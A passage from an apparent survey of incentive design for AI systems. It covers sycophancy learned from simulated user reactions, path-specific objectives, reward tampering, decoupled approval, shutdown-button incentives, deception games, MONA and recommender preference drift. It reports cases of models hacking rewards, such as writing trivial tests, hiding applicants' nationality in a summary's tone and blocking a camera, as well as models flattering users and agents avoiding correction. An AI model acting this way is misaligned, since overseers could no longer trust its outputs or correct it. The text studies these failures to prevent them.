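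*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning can teach a small model to persuade. Training against one simulated listener also made the model more persuasive to two others. But persuasion was the rewarded outcome, so the experiment does not show that models will learn to influence listeners as a means to some other reward.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how such behaviour depends on what the system can observe. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in conversations with simulated users, whose emotional reaction was the reward. They varied only the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from 0 to 50 per cent. They then showed the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. Forum members had judged half of the posters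 to be at fault.

The original model told about 34 per cent of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users did not change this rate, but each additional 10 percentage points of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model's input did not show who wanted validation, so the model became more lenient with everyone. Asking for honesty did not measurably protect at-fault posters from this effect. The rate rose by 11 points for those who asked and by 13 points for those who made no request.

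When the model had access to each user's goal during training, it learned a different policy. It endorsed at least 96 per cent of posters who stated a validation-seeking goal, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter than the original model with at-fault posters who stated other goals. In a causal influence diagram, the versions with and without this access differ by one arrow, from the user's goal to the model's decision. That arrow determines whether the optimal policy can treat users differently, which may explain why Williams and colleagues found targeting in a chatbot that had access to signs of users' traits.

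Because Zhang and colleagues changed only the mix of users, their results are good evidence that the reward caused the leniency. But they measured the model's replies, not whether anyone's view of the dispute changed, so the behavior they found is closer to flattery than to the steering in the smoking and booking tests.

Developers have met similar pressures with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chat models in commercial use, reports that predictions of users' thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the predictions favoured flattery. The developers instead used the predictions as one of several scores for ranking sampled replies. According to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*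 (2026), Han and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to predict positive reactions from live traffic, and found that optimising for them brought a real gain but also pressure towards reward hacking. These reports confirm that real feedback can reward the wrong behaviour, but the evidence that a system will change what people do to earn better ratings still comes mainly from simulated users.

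## Objectives that ignore effects through chosen variables

A recommender has an incentive to change its users' opinions if its reward counts the clicks it gains by doing so. Designers can remove this incentive by not counting those clicks. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an agent on only the part of an action's effect that does not pass through variables the designers want to protect. The reward still depends on these variables, but the calculation uses the values they would have had if the agent had acted in some default way.

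### Delicate state

The proposal is for parts of the environment that are both subtle, meaning hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence can easily do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call such a part delicate state and the rest robust state. A person's political beliefs are an example of delicate state. There are five reasons why a part of the environment might be hard to reward:

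- **It has no proper ranking.** There may be no ethical ordering of users' political views, or it may be wrong to build one into a system.
- **The ranking is vague.** An ordering exists, but nobody trusts the designers to write it down correctly.
- **The reward is unenforceable.** If the delicate state is the code of the reward function, an agent that rewrites the code can also delete the penalty for rewriting it.
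- **The reward is illegal.** Paying a trading system to move the price of an asset may be market manipulation.
- **The omission is structural.** Designers may want one system to ignore something that another system handles, much as judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

A recommender rewarded only for clicks can still have an incentive to change users' opinions, so leaving the delicate variable out of the reward function is not enough. The method protects a delicate state only if that state is stable, meaning accidental influence is unlikely to harm it.

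### Scoring an action

For a single decision, let a be the action under consideration, ā the default action, Z the delicate state and U the total reward. The path-specific objective is

score(a) = average of U(a, Z(ā))

Subtracting the average of U(ā) from every score would leave the ranking of actions unchanged and make each score the natural direct effect of choosing a instead of ā, with the delicate state as the mediator. By contrast, an ordinary agent maximises the average of U(a), so it ranks actions by their total effect.

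Over several time steps, an action can also affect the delicate state indirectly, by changing the robust state first. From the current decision onward, the objective therefore removes every arrow into the delicate state from the agent's actions and from the robust state, but keeps the arrows out of the delicate state. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a default action, and a policy that the agent will follow at later steps.
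2. Predict how the delicate state would develop under the default.
3. For each possible action, simulate the environment with the predicted delicate states in place of the real ones. Let everything else respond as usual, and add up the reward.
4. Train the agent to choose the action with the highest total. At the next decision, start again from the state that the environment has actually reached.

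Beyond a single step, experiments cannot determine these scores, because the robust state is a recanting witness, but a simulator can calculate them.

The model that produces the training scores has no path from the agent's action to Z, so no instrumental control incentive on Z remains. This holds even if the prediction of Z is wrong, as long as the prediction does not depend on the action or on anything the action affects. A bad prediction can make the agent worse at its task, but it does not give the agent a reason to control Z.

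But the real environment still contains the path, so the agent may influence Z while pursuing something else. In the previous section's recommender, with apolitical posts as the default, political posts score 13.4 clicks against 10.6. The path-specific recommender therefore shows political posts, which still changes users' opinions.

The objective changes the decision only when the gain through opinions determines which option scores higher. Suppose political posts directly lose two clicks instead of gaining two, so U = 10 − 2D + 3X + 4DX.

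| Objective | Political posts | Apolitical posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Path-specific, apolitical default | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Path-specific, political default | 12.9 | 12.1 |

The ordinary recommender shows political posts, but the path-specific one with an apolitical default does not. With a political default, the calculation assumes that 70 per cent of users already hold strong opinions, and the path-specific recommender shows political posts too. Neither path-specific version has an incentive to control opinions, yet they show different posts because the agent's behaviour also depends on the default.

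### Three kinds of baseline

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to fill in the delicate state.

| Baseline | What replaces the delicate state | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Its predicted course under a trusted default policy | A good simulation of the environment |
| State | Its predicted course under a rule for how it normally changes | Knowledge of how it normally changes |
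| Fixed | Its value at the time of the decision | A state that changes little without the agent |

They regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as approximations for when a full simulation isn't possible. A fixed baseline is the easiest to apply, but it ignores changes that would have happened anyway. For example, using one to score a news recommender's plan for the next month would mean assuming that an election campaign won't change anyone's opinions. If designers instead let the delicate state respond to the agent's actual behaviour, the result is the ordinary objective.

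The prediction should also not depend on the policy being trained. If it does, the target changes as the agent learns, and the usual proofs that training converges no longer apply.

### Pushing someone into the river

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route takes so much time that the ice cream is worth little when the agent arrives. A person is standing on the short route, next to a river, and the person's position is the delicate state.

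| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1, and the task ends | 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10, and the task ends |
| Push | 0, and the person falls into the river | – |

The standard agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent uses a fixed baseline, so at its first decision it scores every plan as though the person stays on the path. Pushing the person and then taking the short way scores 0, because the person still blocks the short way in the calculation. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it and earns 1 instead of 10. The designers intend this loss, because the stated reward leaves out the harm to the person.

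If the person falls in by accident, the agent's next decision starts from a new baseline, in which the person is already in the river. The short way now scores 10, so the agent takes it, using the person's position without having tried to change it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also consider a fallible agent that acts at random with a 10 per cent chance at each step. This agent sometimes pushes the person by mistake and then takes the short way, which raises its average reward to 1.43.

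To check the results, they add a penalty of 11 for pushing. Under this corrected reward, the standard agent's behaviour is worth −1, the path-specific agent's 1, and the fallible agent's 0.9. A fallible agent that refused the short way even after an accident would do worse, because it would incur the same penalty and collect less reward. Designers could train on the corrected reward in this example, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

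The scores do not strictly rule out pushing. Pushing the person and then taking the long way also scores 1, because the push carries no penalty and the calculation leaves out its result. A small penalty for each extra step would break the tie.

### Earlier proposals of the same form

Several earlier proposals are path-specific objectives with different delicate variables and defaults. The simplest is the frozen preference model, which Everitt and colleagues proposed for the recommender in their paper on agent incentives. Designers train a separate model of what each user likes, freeze it, and reward the recommender for predicted clicks. This method uses a fixed baseline and treats the user's opinions as the delicate state. The recommender still has an incentive to find posts that the original user would click on, but it gains nothing from changing the user's opinions. The prediction must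 not include the effect of earlier posts on those opinions, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on posts offered one at a time. The recommender loses the extra clicks it could get by changing opinions, and until someone updates the model, it also can't adapt to changes in taste that it didn't cause.

In current-reward-function optimisation, the delicate state is the reward function. The agent uses its present reward function to evaluate all future states, even if that function will change. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber and test it on a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The reward function changes to the correct one if the agent passes the user. The agent can also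 step on tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. A standard agent sets both rewards to their maximum and collects both objects.

An agent that scores outcomes with its present reward function can still have an incentive to control that function. If it foresees that a new reward function would change its later actions, it will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. The remaining path runs from the action to the future reward function, then to the agent's future actions, and then to the states that the present function scores. A second version of the agent plans as if it would follow its present reward function at every later step. This cuts the path, so the agent does not avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. Only this second version fully ignores effects through the reward function, but it has no reason to protect a correct reward function from accidental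 damage.

The result holds only if the reward function affects the rest of the world solely through the agent's behaviour. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that, without this condition, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

A third proposal, the counterfactual reward function, uses a policy baseline. The agent maximises the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. On the grid, the safe policy goes to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would then reward it for collecting diamonds, and can start collecting them at once. The agent can't improve its score by tampering with this hypothetical reward function. But if it is unsure what the function would be, it has an incentive to find out, possibly by undesirable means such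 as interrogating the user. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

### Ratings for an action not taken

Decoupled approval removes the incentive by changing how the agent collects feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to the rating.

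Suppose that pressing a button adds 100 to whatever rating arrives next. An agent that receives ratings for the actions it carries out learns to press the button. With decoupled approval, the extra 100 arrives when the agent has pressed the button, whichever action it has asked about. The bonus is therefore just as likely to favour any other query, and on average it cancels out. For an action a, a query k and a corruption c(a), the average update to the policy is

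average of [rating(k) × g(k)] + average of [c(a)] × average of [g(k)]

where g(k) is the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make k more likely. The second term splits into two averages because a and k are independent, and it vanishes because the average of g(k) is zero. (Making some actions more likely makes others less likely.) The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to every query. It would fail if the agent could persuade the supervisor to favour one particular kind of action.

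Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe this as a policy baseline with the agent's own policy as the default. The rating mechanism is the delicate state, and its condition depends on an action drawn separately from that policy rather than on the action being evaluated.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The game stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent could move.

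| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, on stored rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ratings of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, on rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Judging by the last row, agents disturb the blocks in about 6 per cent of episodes even when they gain nothing by it, so decoupling seems to have removed the deliberate tampering. Agents trained with decoupling earned about 7 per cent less reward than an agent with secure feedback. A variant based on another learning algorithm did worse, tampering in 12 per cent of episodes. The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the supervisor was much better informed than a person would usually be.

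### When the agent's own behaviour is the default

An agent can also use its own final policy as the default, but the results can be strange. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an idea from Chris Olah for an agent that ignores its influence on some variable B. The calculation uses two actions, one that determines B and another that determines everything else. A policy is optimal if no other policy would do better at choosing the second action while the original policy still chooses the first.

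In Taylor's example, B is an agent's shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If somebody does, its utility depends on how it shuts down.

| Action | Utility if button not pressed | Utility if button pressed | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | Not pressed, utility 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | Pressed, utility 5 |
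| Make 10 paperclips | 10 | 0 | Pressed, utility 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 | Not pressed, utility 9 |

No single action is optimal. If the agent always shuts down, nobody presses the button, and it would then do better to make paperclips. If it always makes ten paperclips, somebody presses the button, and it would then do better to shut down. The only solution is to shut down half of the time and make paperclips the other half. The button then has a 50 per cent chance of being pressed, and both actions score 5. Destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5, so the agent leaves the button alone, as the designers wanted. But both actions it takes have an actual utility of 0. The score of 5 comes from combinations that never occur, such as shutting down at once when somebody has pressed the button.

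A comment on Taylor's post describes another drawback. Suppose the agent sees a coin land heads, which means that somebody will later press the button, and it should make a paperclip if the button will be pressed and a staple otherwise. Because the calculation draws B afresh, the agent can't use the coin to predict it. If paperclips are worth slightly more, the agent always makes paperclips. It ignores warnings about the button as well as its own influence on whether the button is pressed. The objective of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt can avoid this problem because it uses a prediction of the delicate state based on current conditions, which can include the coin.

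### Deception

A signal can deceive only by influencing what someone else does, so a designer might prevent deception by giving the agent an objective that ignores that influence. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tried this in two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. They say an agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision and the other holds a false belief that the agent doesn't share.

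In the first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. Without any safeguard, the signaller learns to defend every time. The opponent attacks only when it sees a retreat, so a weak signaller gets 2 by bluffing and would get 1 by retreating.

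The path-specific version removes the arrow from the signaller's choice to the opponent's decision during training. The signaller can then affect only its bonus for choosing the action that suits its type, so it learns to retreat when weak. Its average payoff falls from 2.9 to 2.8 against the same opponent. The policy is honest because the direct payoffs happen to favour honesty. If weak signallers also preferred to defend, the same objective would teach them to defend, which would still mislead the opponent.

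In the second game, the signaller knows a number from 0 to 2 and sends a report to a player who has to guess the number. The signaller usually gains when the guess is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong guess. Its report affects its payoff only through the other player's guess. The path-specific objective removes that influence, so all reports score the same and the signaller learns nothing. The objective therefore prevents the signaller from informing or teaching the other player as well as from deceiving them.

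Sahbane and colleagues compare this with shielding, which checks each new policy for deception and rejects any that fail. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. However, it needs a safe starting policy, and its check went through every possible situation, which would be impractical outside such small games.

### Approval in place of later rewards

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) ignores effects through everything that happens after the current step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacks, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. An ordinary agent chooses each action to maximise the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards. A MONA agent maximises

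immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing the action's actual consequences.

If all later states count as the mediator, the immediate reward measures the action's natural direct effect on total reward. An agent trained on this reward alone would be short-sighted, so MONA adds the overseer's approval to supply the missing foresight. The path-specific objective for delicate state inserts a prediction of one part of the environment and simulates the rest, while MONA inserts a judgement about the whole future. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues use the path criterion to show that a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards. The agent does have such an incentive on the current approval, so it may still try to make a bad action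 look good to the overseer.

Experiments in three settings compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which made the reward for passing them easy to earn. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

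In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The correct answers in the data always matched nationality, but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, it presented the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change. The MONA model lacked the extra accuracy that came from using nationality, but its score was roughly the best possible without it.

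The third setting was a grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in, but the MONA agent did not. Another setting, where bidders could collude across a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce stable collusion either.

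The benefit depends on where approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also had a frozen copy of the model make the decision, and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. The approval now included the summary's effect on the reward through the decision. The same problem could arise if the overseer relied on a prediction market. Traders might spot the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was good.

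MONA's general drawback is that the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of a famous move that top players first took for a blunder when the Go program AlphaGo played it. MONA would lose nothing if the overseer's approval were perfect, and if approval is based on how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as it would by imitating the expert. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' reward hacks. MONA also doesn't help with hacks that need only one step, such as writing code that simply returns the answers the tests expect.

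Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA on the camera grid with approval from a trained model. In the original team's published results for a neural-network agent, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases, while MONA with perfect approval led to no hacking and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent. Heath replaced perfect approval with two classifiers, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. The best run with calibrated classifiers showed no hacking but produced the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time.

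Heath attributes this to too little training, since that run had 1,536 steps and the original experiments had about a million. The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that seldom pushes one box into the hole is unlikely to have learned to block the camera and push in two. The classifiers also learned from examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant to work against hacks that the overseer can't recognise.

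## Influence that remains without an incentive

A recommender with no incentive to change its users' opinions can still change them. If political posts get more clicks directly, a path-specific recommender shows them, and users' opinions change as much as they do after ordinary training. Path-specific training removes the incentive to gain clicks by changing opinions, but it does not alter the posts' total effect on those opinions.

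In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that removing an incentive for a behaviour is different from prohibiting it. They also distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, since people should be able to change their minds when they meet good arguments or evidence.

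*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a separate concept for this kind of influence, the impact incentive. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable X if, in at least one possible situation, every optimal policy moves X more than a chosen distance from the value it would have under a baseline policy. Despite the name, the agent need not gain anything from moving X. A diagram permits an impact incentive whenever X and a utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if no path runs from X to utility. Cutting the arrow from opinions to clicks therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on opinions but not an impact incentive.

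### Stability

Path-specific objectives protect only stable variables, meaning those that side effects are unlikely to harm. Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed these objectives, compare a variable that is stable but open to manipulation to a puzzle box. The box opens easily when pressed in the right places, but someone could fumble with it at random, or even use it as a mallet, without opening it. The researchers find a similar distinction in computer security, where requiring users to type out a command before deleting their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, while a secret password helps with both.

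They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions. One harmful example is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but stability is hard to prove. Any manipulable variable can be harmed by some behaviour, so a variable can be stable only under a limited range of behaviour. People's resistance to newspapers and neighbours is therefore weak evidence that they would resist a system that chooses from millions of posts.

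### A recommender that keeps changing its users

Krueger and colleagues built a simulation of news recommendation in which users' interests are unstable by design. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and each step works as follows.

1. A user arrives. Types that are more loyal to the service arrive more often.
2. A small neural network, which sees only the user's type, chooses an article for the top position.
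3. The user clicks on an article according to their interests.
4. The loyalty of that user type changes in proportion to its interest in the top article.
5. The type's interest in the top article's topic rises by 0.003. The simulation then rescales all the type's interests to keep their overall size constant.

Ordinary training teaches the network to predict only the current click. Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, in which 20 recommenders learn in parallel, each with its own copy of the users. Every ten steps, copies of the most accurate recommenders replace the least accurate ones. A recommender does better in this selection if its earlier choices made its users more predictable. With selection, accuracy rose sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster.

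Farquhar and colleagues adapted this simulation and ran it for 2,000 steps with each of 100 random seeds. They treated interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to build loyalty, since a service can earn loyalty fairly by serving people well. They changed only the score used for selection, calculating it as though users' interests had followed a default course. In the three versions of this default, interests stayed at their initial values, changed as they would under simulated random recommendations, or grew slightly stronger in each user's favourite topic at each step.

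All three versions slowed the drift in interests without meaningful loss of accuracy. The random-recommendation default did marginally better than the other two. But none of them stopped the drift, because users always become more interested in what they see. Even a recommender that chose entirely at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender causes more because it repeatedly shows users the same topics.

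The simulation assumes that exposure changes interests, so it doesn't measure how quickly real preferences drift. It does show that simply giving people what they like causes some drift, that selection for predictable users adds more, and that a path-specific score can reduce this added drift.

### Why context swapping ended with more drift

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, context swapping, which moves each agent to another copy of the environment after every step. They first tested it on a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. By cooperating, the agent loses half a point immediately but gains a full point at the next step. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate, but population-based training often produced agents that did. With context swapping, the next agent in that environment collects the extra point, so cooperating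 no longer gives an agent an advantage. Cooperation fell almost to the level seen without selection.

In the recommender simulation of Farquhar and colleagues, context swapping reduced drift at first but increased it later. The constant changes of environment slowed learning, and a recommender that hasn't yet learned users' tastes repeats their favourite topics less often. The changes also acted as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting the quirks of its training data too closely. The recommenders eventually became more accurate, and so showed users their favourite topics more often.

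Context swapping also weakens the incentive without removing it, because each learner returns to the same copy after a fixed number of steps. Krueger and colleagues had already found that swapping didn't noticeably reduce drift in their recommender experiments. They consider it unsuitable there because the copies develop different user populations, which need different recommendations.

### Systematic influence with nothing to gain

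Side effects can also push a variable consistently in one direction. Farquhar and colleagues mention that the content a user finds most interesting may also be the content that would radicalise them. Suppose a video one step more extreme than a user's current views has a 60 per cent chance of a click, while any other video has a 50 per cent chance. Each click on a more extreme video moves the user's views one step. A recommender that maximises clicks will always show the more extreme video, and after ten videos users will have moved six steps on average.

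The recommender gains nothing from this change in the user's views. It can get a 60 per cent chance of a click from a user with any views, as long as it always has something slightly more extreme to show. It therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the user's views. A path-specific objective that holds those views at their present value for each decision would choose the same videos.

*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) identifies the general problem as mutual information, which two variables have when knowing one helps to predict the other. If a protected variable has mutual information with something that raises utility, an agent may systematically shift the protected variable while pursuing utility. Armstrong and Gorman show that mutual information can also mislead an agent that has to learn the effects of its actions from data.

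Their example is a game that chooses opponents for new players to sell weapons. A player who loses to someone with a flashy weapon may overrate that weapon and buy it. To prevent this manipulation, the designers make the system predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons. Suppose the opponent can carry either a longsword or an expensive mace, and the player initially knows that the two are equally good. After losing to the mace, the player overrates maces but has also learned how to use one.

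| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking | Player learns to use | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Original | Longsword | Longsword |
| Mace | Overrates the mace | Mace | Mace |
| Mace (the case to predict) | Original | Mace | Never observed |

The observed cases fit two models, one in which the player's ranking determines the purchase and one in which the player's skill does. If the system learns the ranking model, it predicts that the player in the last row will buy the longsword, so it has no reason to choose the opponent with the mace. If it learns the skill model, it predicts a mace and behaves as though nobody had changed its objective. An unusual player might eventually supply the missing case, but that player's choices could be a poor guide to everyone else's. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks.

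One of the researchers who had defined control incentives replied that a variable can change as a side effect even when there is no incentive to control it. They had added "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than that, because the agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The mace example supports Armstrong, though a correct model of what causes purchases would fix the problem there. A correct model would not help with the extreme videos, because the most clickable choice itself causes the side effect.

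Whether an incentive exists can also depend on what we count as the agent. Carey considers Q-learning, which learns to estimate each action's total future reward and chooses the action with the highest estimate. If the agent's utility is the future reward, the agent has an incentive to control the next state, which affects that reward. If we instead treat only the part that chooses the action as the agent, and take its utility to be the estimate, the next state is merely a side effect, even though the physical system and its influence are the same. A diagram that shows no incentive therefore offers little reassurance if its utility node leaves out what the system learned from.

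### Limiting an effect or removing its use

An impact penalty targets the total effect on a variable. The agent maximises

score = utility − λ × distance of X from its baseline value

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions measure the agent's effect on its surroundings more broadly. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been under the baseline, and attainable utility preservation penalises changes in its ability to achieve a set of other goals.

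In the example of the extreme videos, showing the more extreme one gains 0.1 clicks and moves the user's views by 0.6 steps on average. A penalty of more than a sixth of a click per step therefore stops the recommender from choosing it, but the path-specific objective does not. Carey suggests using penalties similarly when politically motivated creators produce extremist content and the designers want the recommender to suppress it.

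The opposite case starts from an example in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post. A site suggests five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Each cat post has a 50 per cent chance of a click, so five of them get 0.97 clicks on average. The first panda post has only a 40 per cent chance, but anyone who clicks it becomes so fond of pandas that they click all the others. Five panda posts average 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, so an ordinary recommender shows them. With the user's opinion of pandas held fixed, the panda posts average only 0.66 clicks, so a path-specific recommender shows cats.

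A penalty could also prevent the panda strategy, but it would have to exceed 2.6 clicks for each changed opinion. Suppose the same site can offer an astronomy lecture with a 60 per cent chance of a click instead of a familiar video with a 50 per cent chance. Anyone who clicks on the lecture gains a lasting interest in astronomy, which has no effect on later clicks. A penalty large enough to prevent the panda strategy would also keep the site from showing the lecture, because the expected penalty would be more than 15 times the lecture's advantage in clicks. The path-specific recommender shows the lecture and still does not cultivate an interest in pandas. If the designers want to let people discover new interests but not let the system create interests to gain clicks, only the path-specific objective does what they want.

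The lecture and the more extreme video have the same probabilities, so neither method can distinguish them, and someone has to decide which changes are harmful. The path-specific objective allows both, while a penalty of more than a sixth of a click blocks both if it applies equally to a new interest and a step towards extremism.

As Carey notes, a penalty also gives the agent a new instrumental control incentive, because utility now depends on keeping X near its baseline. If the baseline is a user's original opinion, a recommender could gain by talking the user out of a change of opinion that the recommender did not cause.

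Removing an incentive can even make side effects worse, because some incentives lead a system to protect the variable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which clickbait attracts clicks at first but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A recommender that counts only the next click always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it because the loss of trust reduces later clicks. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons. If designers treated trust as delicate and held it fixed in the calculation, the recommender that plans ahead would choose clickbait too.

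Both methods require an estimate of what the variable would have been if the agent had behaved differently. Carey notes that a penalty can avoid this by comparing distributions instead of individuals, since an experiment can measure the share of users who hold each opinion under two policies. But this penalty would miss changes that cancel out, such as equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users swapping sides.

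### Which changes count as natural

When every available policy changes people's preferences, designers need to decide which changes to treat as the baseline. Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose the changes that would occur under a random recommender, which they call natural preference shifts. They regard these as an approximation of the shifts that would occur without a recommender. They would flag large departures from this baseline for investigation. They acknowledge that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the method will also penalise some harmless policies.

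Random recommendations also change preferences, however, so they are not a neutral baseline. In the simulation of Krueger and colleagues, they add equally to a user's interest in every topic on average, so "natural" development there means that the user's interests gradually even out and favourite topics are lost. In the 2022 paper's example, the random recommender moved preferences in the opposite direction from trained recommenders. A chronological feed or no feed would give other baselines, and whether a recommender looks harmless or manipulative could depend on which one is used.

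Carroll and colleagues define the natural course of preferences as how they develop if the system always does nothing. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy leads to a different course. This is closer to Carey's impact incentive than to an instrumental control incentive, so a system can have such an incentive without using anyone's preferences as a means. They compare eight objectives for systems whose users' preferences can change, and find serious drawbacks in all of them. Four of the eight are directly relevant to the choice of baseline.

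| How the objective treats preferences | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Judges everything by the person's initial preferences | Can lock those preferences in |
| Judges each moment by the preferences the person would have had if the system did nothing | Can still cause harmful influence, and gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Judges each moment by current preferences, but forbids any change from their natural course | Often allows only inaction |
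| Accepts a policy only if every preference the person could come to have finds it at least as good as inaction | May allow only inaction |

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how an AI assistant can change a person's preferences even though its objective doesn't count the change. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. The assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet, he would hate it. His initial preferences favour making him a poet, and so do the ones he would keep if the assistant did nothing. An assistant that follows either will therefore change his preferences and leave him miserable.

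Another example shows how much the baseline matters. Bob doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories, but seeing them will make him want more, and he returns to his earlier views if the system stops showing them. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts. Judging by his initial preferences, it should keep showing him conspiracy theories forever, but judging by the preferences he would have if it did nothing, it should soon stop.

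Most people would prefer the influence to stop, but Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make it seem desirable. For example, a child who doesn't want piano lessons might come to love them after starting, but would lose interest again if they ended. The formal model doesn't determine which preferences deserve more weight, so choosing a baseline is a moral decision. The company that builds the system usually makes that decision. If it published how far preferences drift relative to several baselines, outsiders could see how much its safety claims depend on the choice of baseline.

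## Discrimination: direct, indirect and total effects of a protected attribute

Race or sex can influence a hiring decision directly, or indirectly by influencing the schooling and experience that employers consider. US law treats these two effects differently. Researchers who define fairness for algorithms disagree about whether to forbid the direct effect, the total effect or the effect along particular paths.

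### The court's test

In 1996 a US federal appeals court rejected the claim of Cathy Carson, a white woman who said her employer had dismissed her because of her race. According to the opinion, in FindLaw's *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*, the central question in all such cases is whether the employer would have done the same "had the employee been of a different race" and "everything else had remained the same".

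Carson's replacement was also white, but the court held that this didn't rule out discrimination. It imagined an employer that keeps only black workers in the top quarter of the staff and white workers in the top half. A black worker at the 60th percentile loses a job that a white worker would have kept, and hiring another black worker later doesn't undo the discrimination. Carson lost because she hadn't produced enough evidence that race was the real reason for her dismissal.

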